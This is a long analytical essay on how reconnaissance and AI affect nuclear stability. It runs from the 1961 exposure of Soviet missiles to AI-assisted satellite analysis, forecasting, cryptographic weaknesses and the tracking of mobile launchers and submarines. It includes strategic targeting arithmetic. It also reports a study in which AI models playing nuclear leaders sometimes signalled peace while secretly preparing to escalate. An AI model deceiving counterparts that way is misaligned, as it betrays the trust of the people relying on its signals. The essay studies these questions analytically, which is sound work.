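The answer, which came a week later, was that missiles on routine standby would need up to three hours to fire, but crews on full alert with fuelled missiles could fire in 5 to 10 minutes. Since Kaysen's bombs would have fallen over a period of up to 15 minutes, an alert crew might have had time to launch after the first explosion. The plan therefore depended on catching the Soviet Union unprepared during a confrontation that gave it good reason to be ready.

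On October 11 Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended SIOP-62 and offered no smaller alternative, which Burr treats as a tacit rejection. Kennedy was already writing privately to Khrushchev to seek a settlement, and on October 17 Khrushchev dropped his deadline. The evidence shows that exposing Soviet weakness led serious people to consider a disarming strike, but not that the United States came close to ordering one.

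### Telling Moscow

Khrushchev could still hope that Washington believed him until October 21, 1961, when Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, spoke to business leaders in Virginia. Gilpatric gave no figure for Soviet missiles, but he said, in a passage that Burr quotes, that the Iron Curtain was not solid enough to make Americans "accept at face value the Kremlin's boasts".

Time magazine printed long excerpts. Gilpatric claimed that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by attacking first. He presented this as reassurance about a second strike. A Soviet general would probably also have concluded that if the Americans could do that much after absorbing an attack, they could do far more by starting one.

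The speech was deliberate policy. Kennedy read it in advance, and his national security adviser drafted parts of it. Gilpatric recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986) that the administration wanted to convince Moscow that the United States would stand firm over Berlin, and to persuade its allies to spend more on conventional forces. The speech cannot explain why Khrushchev dropped his deadline, because he had done so four days earlier.

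The United States still bought many missiles after better information lowered its estimate of Soviet forces. The Air Force wanted several thousand Minutemen, a new intercontinental missile, and later reduced its request to 2,000. Kaysen and the president's science adviser thought the lower estimate meant that 500 or 600 would be enough. The administration settled on 1,000. Kaysen said in an interview that the defense secretary also had to consider the Air Force's demands and what Kennedy had said in his campaign. Khrushchev's bluff thus left the Soviet Union facing a larger American arsenal even after the bluff had failed.

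### Did exposure lead to the missiles in Cuba?

In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to send nuclear missiles to Cuba. One explanation is that he was responding to Washington's discovery of how few intercontinental missiles he had. The Soviet Union had hundreds of medium-range missiles, which could reach Washington from Cuba. The plan called for 40 launchers there, while the September estimate's main figure for the whole Soviet intercontinental force was 10 to 25. Building more launch sites at home would have been slower, since analysts thought even the simpler ones took about two years.

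Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, stresses American superiority and the Jupiter missiles the United States had placed in Turkey. He argues that Moscow was right to suspect Washington of finding a first strike attractive, because the Kennedy administration had "strongly considered" one over Berlin. Burr's papers don't support a claim that strong. Burr writes that officials considered the idea briefly, and the surviving record of the September 20 meeting contains no discussion of Kaysen's alternative.

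The rival explanation is that Khrushchev sent the missiles to protect Cuba. The United States had sponsored a failed invasion by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and it did not give up afterward. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the defense official Paul Nitze, the head of the Navy left a National Security Council meeting on May 5, 1961, with the understanding that the United States would probably have to intervene in Cuba "sooner or later". In his memoirs, Khrushchev gave the defense of Cuba as his main reason, although he added that the missiles would have evened the balance of power.

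The weapons Khrushchev sent fit both motives, defending Cuba and improving the strategic balance. Missiles able to reach most of the United States were more than he needed to stop an invasion. But he also sent about 40,000 troops and short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion force, which did nothing for the strategic balance. The secrecy weakens the case that he meant to defend Cuba, since a hidden missile can't deter an invader. It doesn't rule that motive out, because he planned to announce the missiles in November, once they were ready.

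Even if the nuclear balance was a large part of Khrushchev's reasoning, its exposure may not have been. He knew how weak his forces were before any satellite photographed them, and he would have wanted to fix this anyway. After Gilpatric's speech he could no longer bluff, which probably made a quick remedy more attractive. The speech may also have made an American attack seem more likely. No evidence discussed here shows that he would have left the missiles at home if Washington had kept quiet. The evidence seems to justify only the claim that exposure was one contributing cause, of unknown size.

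Reconnaissance also helped end the danger. On October 14, 1962, a U-2 photographed the missile sites before all of them were ready, giving Kennedy about a week to consider his response in private. If he had first learned of the missiles from Khrushchev in November, all the sites would have been ready.

### Satellites and the treaties of 1972

The Soviet Union began launching its own photographic satellites in 1962. Its diplomats proposed a ban on spying from space that year but dropped the demand in 1963, by which time Soviet satellites were working. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues in *Cold War in Space* that satellites on both sides ended the shortage of intelligence that had marked the early Cold War.

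Satellites also let the United States and the Soviet Union verify arms limits without inspectors, on whom negotiators in the 1950s could not agree. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement freezing their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side would check compliance by "national technical means", a phrase that covered satellites without mentioning them. Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or impede it through deliberate concealment. The American government did not publicly admit to photographing the Soviet Union from orbit until 1978.

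The agreement limited launchers because satellites could count them. A silo takes a long time to dig and stays in place, whereas a spare missile can be stored out of sight in a shed. Mobile land-based missiles were harder to deal with. The negotiators could not agree to ban them, and the United States declared unilaterally that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

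In 1972 satellites met both of Coe and Vaynman's conditions for monitoring an arms agreement. They could show whether either side was digging new silos. They also revealed the location of every existing silo, but this was of limited use to an attacker because missiles were not yet accurate enough to reliably destroy hardened silos, and each side also had missiles at sea.

The historian John Lewis Gaddis gave reconnaissance much of the credit for the absence of war between the superpowers. In his 1986 essay "The Long Peace", he suggested that the "reconnaissance revolution" might rival the nuclear one in importance. He argued that it had made surprise attack harder and arms control possible.

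### Do satellites reduce conflict in general?

In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) tested part of this idea on many countries. They combined data from 1950 to 2010 on which states had reconnaissance satellites with records of militarised disputes, in which one government threatened, displayed or used force against another. Their theory is that satellites make surprise attacks harder, so governments have less to gain from attempting them. They found that satellites were associated with fewer serious disputes, and in a summary for the Lowy Institute they concluded that space reconnaissance appears to have contributed to peace.

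The result is useful evidence against the view that being watched is generally dangerous, but weaker evidence about nuclear forces. The states that could afford satellites in those years were mostly large powers, and many had nuclear weapons. These states might have avoided serious disputes anyway, and statistical adjustments can only partly correct for that. The theory is also not mainly about disarming strikes. A satellite that spots tanks gathering at a border helps the defender, but one that finds a missile site may help an attacker destroy it. An average over sixty years could also hide a few very dangerous months, and a secret memorandum like Kaysen's would not count as a dispute.

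As Russian troops massed around Ukraine before the 2022 invasion, Gartzke and Early wrote that exposure is not always enough to stop an aggressor. Newspapers around the world published commercial satellite pictures of the build-up, but Russia invaded anyway. Gartzke and Early later pointed out that the pictures still helped Ukrainian soldiers prepare for attacks.

### What had changed by 1972

The dangerous phase differed from the stable one in two ways. In 1961 only the United States had working spy satellites, but by 1972 both sides did. Over the same years, the Soviet Union replaced a few exposed launch pads with a large and much better protected force. Because these changes happened together, we can't cleanly separate their effects from this history alone, but there are reasons to think that protection did more to reduce the danger of a disarming strike.

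In 1961, Soviet officials could also learn a great deal about American forces from newspapers, congressional hearings and the partial inventory Gilpatric gave them. But they lacked a force that could survive an attack once the other side had located it. The September analysts called the Soviet launch complexes "highly vulnerable" because nothing shielded them and each pair of pads stood only three or four nautical miles from the next.

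By 1972 a raid like Kaysen's had become hopeless, even though American cameras were far better and the United States knew where more Soviet weapons were. The Soviet Union had about 1,600 intercontinental launchers, most of them in hardened silos, and submarines that the U.S. Navy could follow only some of the time. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972) discussed the possible retirement of the old unprotected sites, the kind that satellites had photographed under construction in 1961.

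Mutual observation let each government check for itself that the other was keeping the agreement and not preparing to attack, which is why Moscow could accept in 1972 much of what it had refused when Eisenhower proposed Open Skies. In 1961, satellites of its own might have given the Soviet Union some warning of an attack by showing unusual activity at American bomber bases, but they would not have made the missiles at Plesetsk any harder to hit.

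## What can AI reveal that states used to keep hidden?

In 1961 American analysts had satellite photographs of much of the Soviet Union, but they needed about a year to work out how few missiles it had. AI can shorten that kind of delay a great deal. It helps much less with cloud cover or the hours between satellite passes. Predicting a government's decisions is harder still, because photographs don't show them.

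### From raw data to an exposed secret

An intelligence service trying to expose a hidden force usually works in five steps. It collects data, detects objects in them, combines several sources, tracks what it has found, and infers facts that no sensor recorded.

Software can help choose where to point cameras, but it can't recover what no sensor recorded. Planet Labs, a Californian company, has more than two hundred satellites that can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. No other commercial firm matches that frequency, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). Even so, a truck photographed at noon one day could be several hundred kilometres away by noon the next.

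AI has changed detection the most. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) tested an early version at the University of Missouri. They trained a neural network on fewer than 100 pictures of Chinese air-defence sites and many more of ordinary land nearby, then ran it over about 88,640 square kilometres of south-eastern China, an area slightly smaller than Portugal. The network cut the search to about 2,100 candidate locations. Four people with no experience of analysing satellite images then checked the candidates in about 42 minutes on average. That was 81 times faster than searching by eye, which implies that the older method took about 57 hours.

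Both methods scored about 90 percent on F1, a measure that combines the share of real sites found with the share of reported sites that were real. The area held only 16 known sites, so more than 99 percent of the network's candidates were false alarms, and the human check was essential. The 42 minutes do not include the many hours computers spent preparing and scanning the images.

The network looked for launch pads and the roads between them, which stay in place for years. Marcum and colleagues warned that a single image often can't show whether a site is active, because crews move the missiles between sites or store them in nearby buildings. Finding a missile site is therefore much easier than finding its missiles. The next section discusses this problem for nuclear launchers.

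Combining sources, which analysts call fusion, removes many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 hillsides conceal a command post, and an image detector catches 90 percent of the real ones but also flags 5 percent of the empty hillsides. It will flag 9 real posts and about 50 empty hillsides, so only about 15 percent of its reports are correct. Suppose a radio receiver is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to the detector's. Both instruments will flag about 8 real posts and 2 or 3 empty hillsides, so about three in four of their shared reports are correct. If the same decoys trigger both instruments, however, the second removes few false alarms.

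The US military used this approach in its 2026 war with Iran. Its Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other data on enemy positions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. That total doesn't show how many targets Maven found, or how many an older system would have missed. Critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths.

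Tracking combines separate sightings of a ship or aircraft into a record of its movements. Ships and aircraft often broadcast their positions, and software can match these signals to photographs far faster than people can. Crews can switch the signals off or falsify them, but over months even careful crews may show habits. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, is based partly on interviews with senior security officials. In one, Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that AI could help enemies find American forces "because we have patterns in the way we do operations".

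The last step is inference. An analyst who sees tanker aircraft arrive at a base may conclude that bombers will follow, and may estimate how far they will fly. AI can compare many such clues at once. But an air force moves the same tankers whether it has decided to attack or wants to frighten a government into concessions, so inferences about purpose are less reliable than inferences about equipment.

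### Labelled pictures of American bases

The Iran war also showed that a private company can do much of this work. MizarVision, founded in the Chinese city of Hangzhou in 2021, uses AI to label aircraft, ships and missile defences in satellite images. Images credited to the firm circulated on Chinese and Western social media around the start of the war. They showed the movements of two American carrier groups and the number and types of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, as described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026).

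The evidence that MizarVision published such images is strong. The U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced sanctions on the firm on May 8 for publishing open-source images of American military activity during the war.

There is weaker evidence that Iran used the images to aim weapons. Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* reports that Iranian forces did so, and that automatic labelling let operators identify equipment in minutes instead of hours. The report relies on US defence intelligence cited by ABC News, with no named official. The State Department accused two other Chinese companies of more direct help, saying that The Earth Eye had supplied imagery to Iran and Chang Guang had photographed American and allied bases in response to Iranian requests.

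Iran may also have had its own satellite. Ifri (2026), a French research institute, cites a Financial Times report that the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards bought a Chinese satellite in late 2024 for about $36.6 million. The satellite reportedly photographed American bases before and after the Iranian strikes of March 2026, which would have helped Iran choose targets and assess the damage.

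On July 17, Iranian missiles hit the sleeping quarters of American troops at a base in Jordan and killed three soldiers. *Chinese satellite intel linked to Iranian strikes that killed three American soldiers* (Sunil, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that US officials linked the attack to imagery from Chinese entities. China denied that its companies were involved. Experts the Journal consulted thought the imagery was probably only one part of Iran's intelligence effort.

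MizarVision claims more than the evidence supports. The company says on its website that it tracked the American build-up before the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, "months in advance". Yet analysts told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the operation had surprised Beijing. Another Hangzhou firm, Jing'an Technology, released what it called a recording of communications between two American stealth bombers, then deleted it. American officials doubted that Chinese companies could intercept such communications.

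The images MizarVision published mostly showed large objects in places that a capable government already watched. The firm labelled that information, published it and made it easy to obtain. This matters to a country with few analysts of its own, but it is much less than finding a force that is trying to hide. When asked about adversaries passing information to Iran, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that "ultimately we move things around".

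### Sellers restrict their pictures

On March 6, Planet Labs began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf region by four days. On March 11, it extended the delay to two weeks and added Iran. On April 4, the company said it would withhold the images indefinitely because the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so (Shakil 2026, Reuters). Vantor, a larger supplier to the American government, also limited access but said it was following its own policy.

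Planet and Vantor both denied selling to MizarVision. Planet said it had checked that MizarVision's wartime images did not come from Planet satellites, and Vantor said it sold nothing to Chinese entities. Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iran had used any American company's images. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center, told the magazine that a two-week delay would be enough to stop an enemy from using the images for targeting.

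Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports that Planet had partly restored access by late November. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said competitors, including Chinese ones, had quickly offered pictures of the same places. The restrictions therefore probably limited what the public could see more than what Iran could see.

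Even newspaper reporters found ways around them. The Washington Post compared images that Iran had released of its own strikes with older Planet pictures and low-resolution European ones. Its reporters fused these sources largely by hand and identified 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites. That was many more than the government had acknowledged, and the United States had preferred not to discuss the damage.

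### How well can AI forecast decisions?

Pruet and colleagues write that AI has recently learned to forecast world events about as accurately as experts, but the research they cite is more mixed. Forecasting studies usually report a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. Someone who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

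In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues built a forecasting system that searched the news and scored 0.179 (lower is better), against 0.149 for the combined predictions of human forecasters on the same questions. In a 2025 paper, Janna Lu found that newer models beat the human crowd but were still well behind superforecasters, people with long records of unusually accurate predictions. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best model on its ForecastBench test scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. The institute projected from the trend that models would match superforecasters around late 2026, so they may already have done so.

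A good average score doesn't show that a model can predict a nuclear crisis. Suppose one model puts the chance of nuclear use at 1 percent every year, and another puts it at 5 percent. On the Brier score, where 0 is perfect, the first gets 0.0001 after each peaceful year and the second gets 0.0025. Even after decades of peace, their averages would differ by only 0.0024, although the second model's estimate of the danger is five times the first's.

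The Missouri network could learn from dozens of similar Chinese missile sites, and anyone could check its answers by looking at the picture. A model predicting leaders' decisions would have fewer examples to learn from, because only a handful of leaders have faced a serious nuclear crisis, and they faced different rivals over different issues. Leaders also mislead people about their intentions, which, unlike a camouflaged vehicle, have no physical location. A president can promise restraint in public while ordering an attack in private.

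A rival may want to predict a decision that a leader hasn't made yet. Even a perfect record of everything said in the White House on the first morning of the Cuban missile crisis would not have contained Kennedy's eventual decision. Unlike a parked launcher, a leader who learns of a forecast can also decide to prove it wrong.

Forecasts can still be useful to a potential attacker. Like the imperfect detector of armed states described earlier, a forecast only has to push the attacker's estimate of the risk below the level the attacker will accept. Even a wrong forecast would do this if the attacker believed it.

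### Simulated nuclear crises

A planner who lacks real precedents can ask AI to invent some. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The scenarios included tests of an alliance, contests over resources and fears of a first strike.

1. In each turn, both models first assessed the situation, including the opponent's intentions and credibility.
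2. Each then forecast the opponent's next action and gave its confidence in the forecast.
3. Each chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Neither could see the other's choice for that turn.
4. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

The language models could choose actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They sometimes signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to escalate. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, although some reduced the level of violence. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Conflicts moved faster when both sides were highly credible, which is a reason to doubt that believable signals always calm a crisis. These results may not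 apply to human leaders, who have often backed down.

The results also show how easily a forecaster could go wrong. Claude won all of its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and three quarters of those with one. Payne describes one model that seemed passive until a deadline threatened it with defeat, and then became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. A forecaster who had watched only the games without a deadline would have badly misjudged that model, but researchers can replay a model's crises as often as they like, which they can't do with a head of state.

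### False confidence from generated scenarios

Payne argues that simulations can help strategists only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. He cites an earlier comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models acted much more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models also failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. A planner who asked for simulations of a cautious rival and a reckless one might therefore see both behave in much the same way.

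More simulations won't necessarily make a prediction more reliable. Suppose a planner simulates a crisis 1,000 times and the rival backs down in 950 of the runs. If the model understands the rival's leader, the real rival has about a 95 percent chance of backing down. But if there is a 30 percent chance that the model has misunderstood the leader so badly that its runs are worthless, and the planner's best guess in that case is even odds, the estimate falls to 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 50, or 81.5 percent. Another 10,000 runs of the same model would not reduce that 30 percent chance.

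The models' written reasoning can add to the problem. Payne's models produced about 780,000 words of it, roughly three times the length of the recorded deliberations of Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. A detailed account of why a rival would give way may persuade a general more than a percentage alone, even though it rests on no additional evidence about the rival. Pruet and colleagues note that better understanding can encourage military adventures by making leaders confident of victory. A convincing but mistaken scenario could have the same effect.

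### Social and technological secrets

Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will shorten the time for which states can keep secrets. They divide secrets into two kinds.

Social secrets are facts about people, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans. They stay secret partly because of guards and locked rooms, and partly because human behaviour is hard to predict. The paper suggests that, in the extreme case, AI might roughly reconstruct a private discussion that nobody had leaked or overheard. The forecasting evidence so far doesn't come close to showing that AI could do this for a nuclear decision. It seems much more plausible that AI could infer from travel and staffing that a meeting on war plans had taken place.

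Technological secrets concern the physical world or mathematics, so anyone clever enough can rediscover them. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret, but academics independently discovered and published it years later. AI could make such rediscoveries more common. A state that loses a blueprint to a spy has some chance of catching the spy. If a rival uses AI to work out the same design independently, there is no theft to detect, and the state may keep relying on the design's secrecy without knowing that the rival has it.

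AI could also create new secrets. Researchers in a small data centre might make a major military discovery with little activity visible to satellites. Pruet and colleagues therefore think that AI could shorten the life of a state's own secrets while making its rivals' secrets harder to uncover. They leave open how large either change will be and note that testing existing models would give little warning about future ones.

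The kind of AI progress that threatens a secret depends on how long the secret has to last. A mobile launcher's position may need to stay secret only until the crew moves, so the danger is faster intelligence collection and detection. The United States protects some information for 50 or 75 years, and some weapons designs indefinitely. Those secrets have to survive decades of scientific progress, including any that AI brings about.

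### Weaknesses in encryption

Encryption protects secrets while they travel between computers. Pruet and colleagues warned in February 2026 that AI's growing ability in mathematics might threaten even the newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government that their research had uncovered cryptographic weaknesses. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

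According to a December summary on the news site Digg, the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The joint statement announced no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. She argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

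The disclosures don't show that any government can now read another's military messages. A weakness may reduce the work needed to break a code without making an attack practical. An attacker also has to intercept the messages, and governments may protect their most sensitive ones with methods that the findings don't affect. Because the details are restricted, outsiders can't tell which systems are at risk.

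AI makes it harder to assume that today's encrypted messages will stay secret for decades. A rival can record them now and wait for a better way to decrypt them, a practice the US standards agency calls "harvest now, decrypt later". Switching to stronger encryption protects only future messages, and governments take years to do it.

How much a decoded message threatens nuclear deterrence depends heavily on its age. A ten-year-old order to a missile crew doesn't show where the crew is tonight, but an enemy with ten years of such orders might work out how the crew chooses its hiding places. Breaking a code still in use would be much more dangerous. Pruet and colleagues warn that an enemy could then send false messages as well as read real ones, causing a misunderstanding that leads to escalation.

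## How well can AI find mobile missiles and submarines?

States put missiles on trucks and submarines so that a rival can't aim at them in advance, as it can at a silo. Public evidence suggests that the trucks are becoming easier to find, mainly because there are more radar satellites, and that small countries are the most exposed. Submarines in deep water are still very hard to find. AI helps with both searches, but noise and distance are bigger obstacles at sea than a shortage of analysts.

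### How a mobile launcher hides

Mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles are conspicuous. The Soviet SS-25 launcher weighed more than 100 tons and travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a field kitchen and at least one security vehicle. In peacetime Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons at known locations, according to Pimpale's online essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (June 2026). In a crisis the convoys would leave their garrisons, and their safety would then depend on parking out of sight and moving again after any sighting.

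The most useful sensor for finding mobile missiles is probably synthetic aperture radar. A satellite sends out pulses as it moves along its orbit and combines the echoes into a picture as sharp as a much larger antenna would give. This works at night and through cloud. Commercial satellites now offer detail down to 25 centimetres, and better processing lets them picture moving trucks, which older ones mostly could not. But the radar points sideways, so a mountain can block its view of a road. Cameras can photograph the valley from directly overhead in daylight and clear weather. A drone can watch one stretch of road for hours if it survives the air defences, and radio receivers can pick up a convoy's messages when it sends any.

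Radar can also pick out moving vehicles by the slight change in frequency of their echoes. The United States used to do this from an aircraft, the E-8 JSTARS, which could tell tanks from trucks. It is now developing satellites to replace the aircraft, and Pimpale reports that the first launches are planned for 2028. The number of satellites and their radar resolution are secret. Pimpale expects them to distinguish launchers from ordinary trucks, but this is an inference from what the aircraft could do.

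### How far a launcher can get

A sighting of a mobile launcher goes out of date quickly. If a launcher drives at 50 km/h and satellites pass over every 20 minutes, it can be anywhere within about 17 km of its last position by the next pass, an area of about 870 square kilometres. This area grows with the square of the time between sightings, so halving the time cuts the area to a quarter.

The last column of the table gives the minimum number of nuclear warheads needed to cover the circle, assuming that each would disable any launcher within 3 km.

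| Minutes since the last sighting | Farthest the launcher can be (km) | Area to cover (km²) | Warheads needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 7,850 | 278 |
| 30 | 25 | 1,960 | 70 |
| 20 | 16.7 | 870 | 31 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 220 | 8 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 55 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 1 |

A mobile launcher can keep moving until the warhead lands, so the attacker has to count the time it takes to find the launcher in an image, retarget a missile, and wait for the missile to arrive. In 1988 the US Air Force calculated that new procedures could cut the time to retarget ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes, according to Long and Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015). An intercontinental missile then flies for about half an hour. Even if a satellite saw the launcher just as retargeting began, the launcher would have 42 minutes to drive up to 35 km away. A missile from a submarine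 near the coast can arrive in under 10 minutes, which would cut the total to about 22 minutes and the distance to about 18 km. In this example, moving the weapons closer helps the attacker more than any improvement in the satellites could.

AI mainly reduces the time needed to analyze images. If an analyst takes half an hour to find a mobile launcher in a radar image, the launcher can travel 25 km in that time. Software that finds it in a minute cuts that distance to less than 1 km.

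The circle overstates the area the launcher could reach, because a vehicle of that size can use only certain roads. On a single road with no turnings, a launcher that drives for 20 minutes at 50 km/h in either direction must be somewhere on a 33 km stretch. Six warheads could cover that stretch, compared with 31 for the full circle. If the launcher stays parked after the satellite has passed, one warhead is enough.

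### Shelters and tunnels

Satellite orbits are predictable, so a missile crew can wait in a shelter until the satellite has gone and then drive to the next one. Pimpale estimates that the gap between radar passes over a given region is now about 30 minutes, which is enough time to drive 25 km. If the gap were 5 minutes, the shelters would have to be about 4 km apart, and with continuous coverage crews could no longer move between them unseen.

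*Tracking mobile missiles*, a 2025 study by Thomas MacDonald that Pimpale summarises, considers other responses a government could make, such as routing patrols through mountains, jamming the radar, running decoys or covering roads with metal mesh fine enough to block the signal. Pimpale thinks a government could do most of this within months. Mesh would also block phone and satellite navigation signals, so a government would probably put it on remote government roads. Cameras can see through mesh, so it would need a layer of opaque cloth, and even then a laser tuned to exhaust gases might detect an engine running underneath.

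A few hundred kilometres of covered road would protect the launchers, but an attacker would know where the tunnels were. At 6 km of road per warhead, destroying 480 km of tunnel would take about 80 warheads. That might be more than an attacker wanted to use, but the protection would come from the number of warheads required rather than from the difficulty of finding launchers on a country's roads. The United States considered comparable shelter networks for its MX missile in the 1980s and gave them up.

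### Soviet launchers and Iraqi Scuds

The United States has worked on this problem since the 1980s, and Long and Green argue that scholars have badly underrated the results. The Soviet Union deployed the mobile SS-25 missile in 1985, and that July a presidential directive called for a way to attack movable targets "on an urgent basis". According to an official history of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, the standard was the ability to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force.

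Radio offered two ways to find a launcher. Several receivers that pick up the same transmission can locate its source, although satellites alone could narrow this only to an area several kilometres across. Reading the messages could give a much more precise location. If a crew reports that it has reached site 14, analysts who have followed the convoys long enough to know which clearing is site 14 have the launcher's exact position. A tanker driver arranging where to refuel the launcher might also reveal its position. Building this knowledge takes years of peacetime listening, so a government has to start long before a crisis.

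It is hard to say how well it worked. Censors have blacked out the two pages on mobile missiles in the agency's history. A Russian officer, relying on Western press reports, wrote that intercepted radio signals gave away the positions of the rail-mobile SS-24 missile. The stealth drone meant to track launchers in real time never entered service. Long and Green conclude that the techniques had at least some success, and this evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger conclusion.

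Sceptics usually cite the 1991 Gulf War, when coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a confirmed kill. Long and Green think this is a poor guide to a nuclear war. American intelligence hadn't mapped the Scuds' launch sites and hiding places beforehand, and the Scud weighed less than half as much as Russia's SS-25 mobile missile. Pilots with conventional bombs had to find the launcher itself, and they took few risks because the missiles were inaccurate and could not reach the United States.

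The Iraqis also sent their orders by landline and courier, so there was little to intercept. A nuclear state could do the same, but Long and Green reply that its crews would then be isolated and slow to receive an order to fire, unless the government gave them authority to launch on their own. That seems right, so a state that hides from radio receivers would lose some control over its weapons.

### Small countries and large ones

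Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, made the best-known case that technology is undermining both concealment and hardening. They modelled how much of North Korea's road network modern sensors could observe and concluded that the country's mobile missile launchers were vulnerable. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, found the analysis impressive but warned that it could leave readers with an exaggerated impression. Lieber and Press concede in a footnote that the North Korean results can't be applied directly to Russia or China. China has about 80 times North Korea's area, and Russia about 140 times.

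Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas also challenged the article in "New Era or New Error?", an exchange that includes a reply from Lieber and Press (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2019), *Correspondence*). Lieber told Inside Science that the North Koreans would have countermeasures for whatever technology the United States developed.

Wu's *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) modelled nuclear exchanges between China and the Soviet Union in 1984, and between China and the United States in 2000 and 2010. China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in all three cases. Wu infers that Chinese leaders think it takes very little to deter an attack. A force that might not survive an attack relies on the attacker being unsure it has found every missile. Better tracking with AI would therefore weaken China's deterrent more than that of a state whose missiles would certainly survive.

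*Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, judges that China's missile submarines are probably not survivable. China keeps one of its six Type 094 submarines on patrol at a time, and CSIS rates the type as roughly 100 times as noisy as its American and Russian counterparts. In a crisis, allied navies would probably confine these submarines to waters from which their missiles can't reach most of the United States.

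### How the United States followed Soviet submarines

Radio and light fade within a short distance in seawater, but sound can travel for hundreds of miles. It moves fast in the warm water near the surface, slows as the water cools, and speeds up again at depth because of the pressure. Sound waves bend toward the slow layer and stay in it, losing little strength. From the early Cold War, the US Navy laid hydrophones (underwater microphones) on the seabed to listen to this layer. The network, called SOSUS, gave only a rough position for a Soviet submarine, so an aircraft or a quiet attack submarine then went to find it.

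Early Soviet submarines were easier to find because their missiles had a short range, so they had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten American cities. American submarines detected them on the way and sometimes followed them for a whole patrol. Long and Green report that they followed so closely that the submarines collided at least three times in 1970.

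In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could hit the United States from near the Soviet coast, so the boats no longer had to pass the hydrophones. They stayed in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, where Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them and the shallow water carried sound less well than the open ocean. Western analysts called these defended waters bastions.

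The Americans followed them in. Attack submarines waited outside the ports, ships towed long lines of hydrophones, and the Navy built temporary listening networks it could lay quickly. American submarines also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables on the seabed, which revealed Soviet patrol schedules and tactics. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said the Navy could "do a body count and know exactly where they were".

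Outside experts had thought this impossible. The physicist Richard Garwin called it inconceivable that anyone could secretly trail a whole fleet for long. Jeremiah's remark is one commander's recollection, and most of what signals intelligence contributed is still classified. But Soviet behaviour supports him to some extent. Moscow, which had a spy ring inside the US Navy, acted as if it took the threat to its submarines seriously.

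Public assurances that submarines were safe were wrong in the 1970s, which is a reason to discount similar assurances today. The Soviet Union, whose submarines were exposed, adapted without having to make them silent. It gave them longer-range missiles and moved them, which tied down much of its navy as guards.

### Why modern submarines are harder to hear

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) is the most detailed public assessment of whether the Americans or anyone else could do this again. Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

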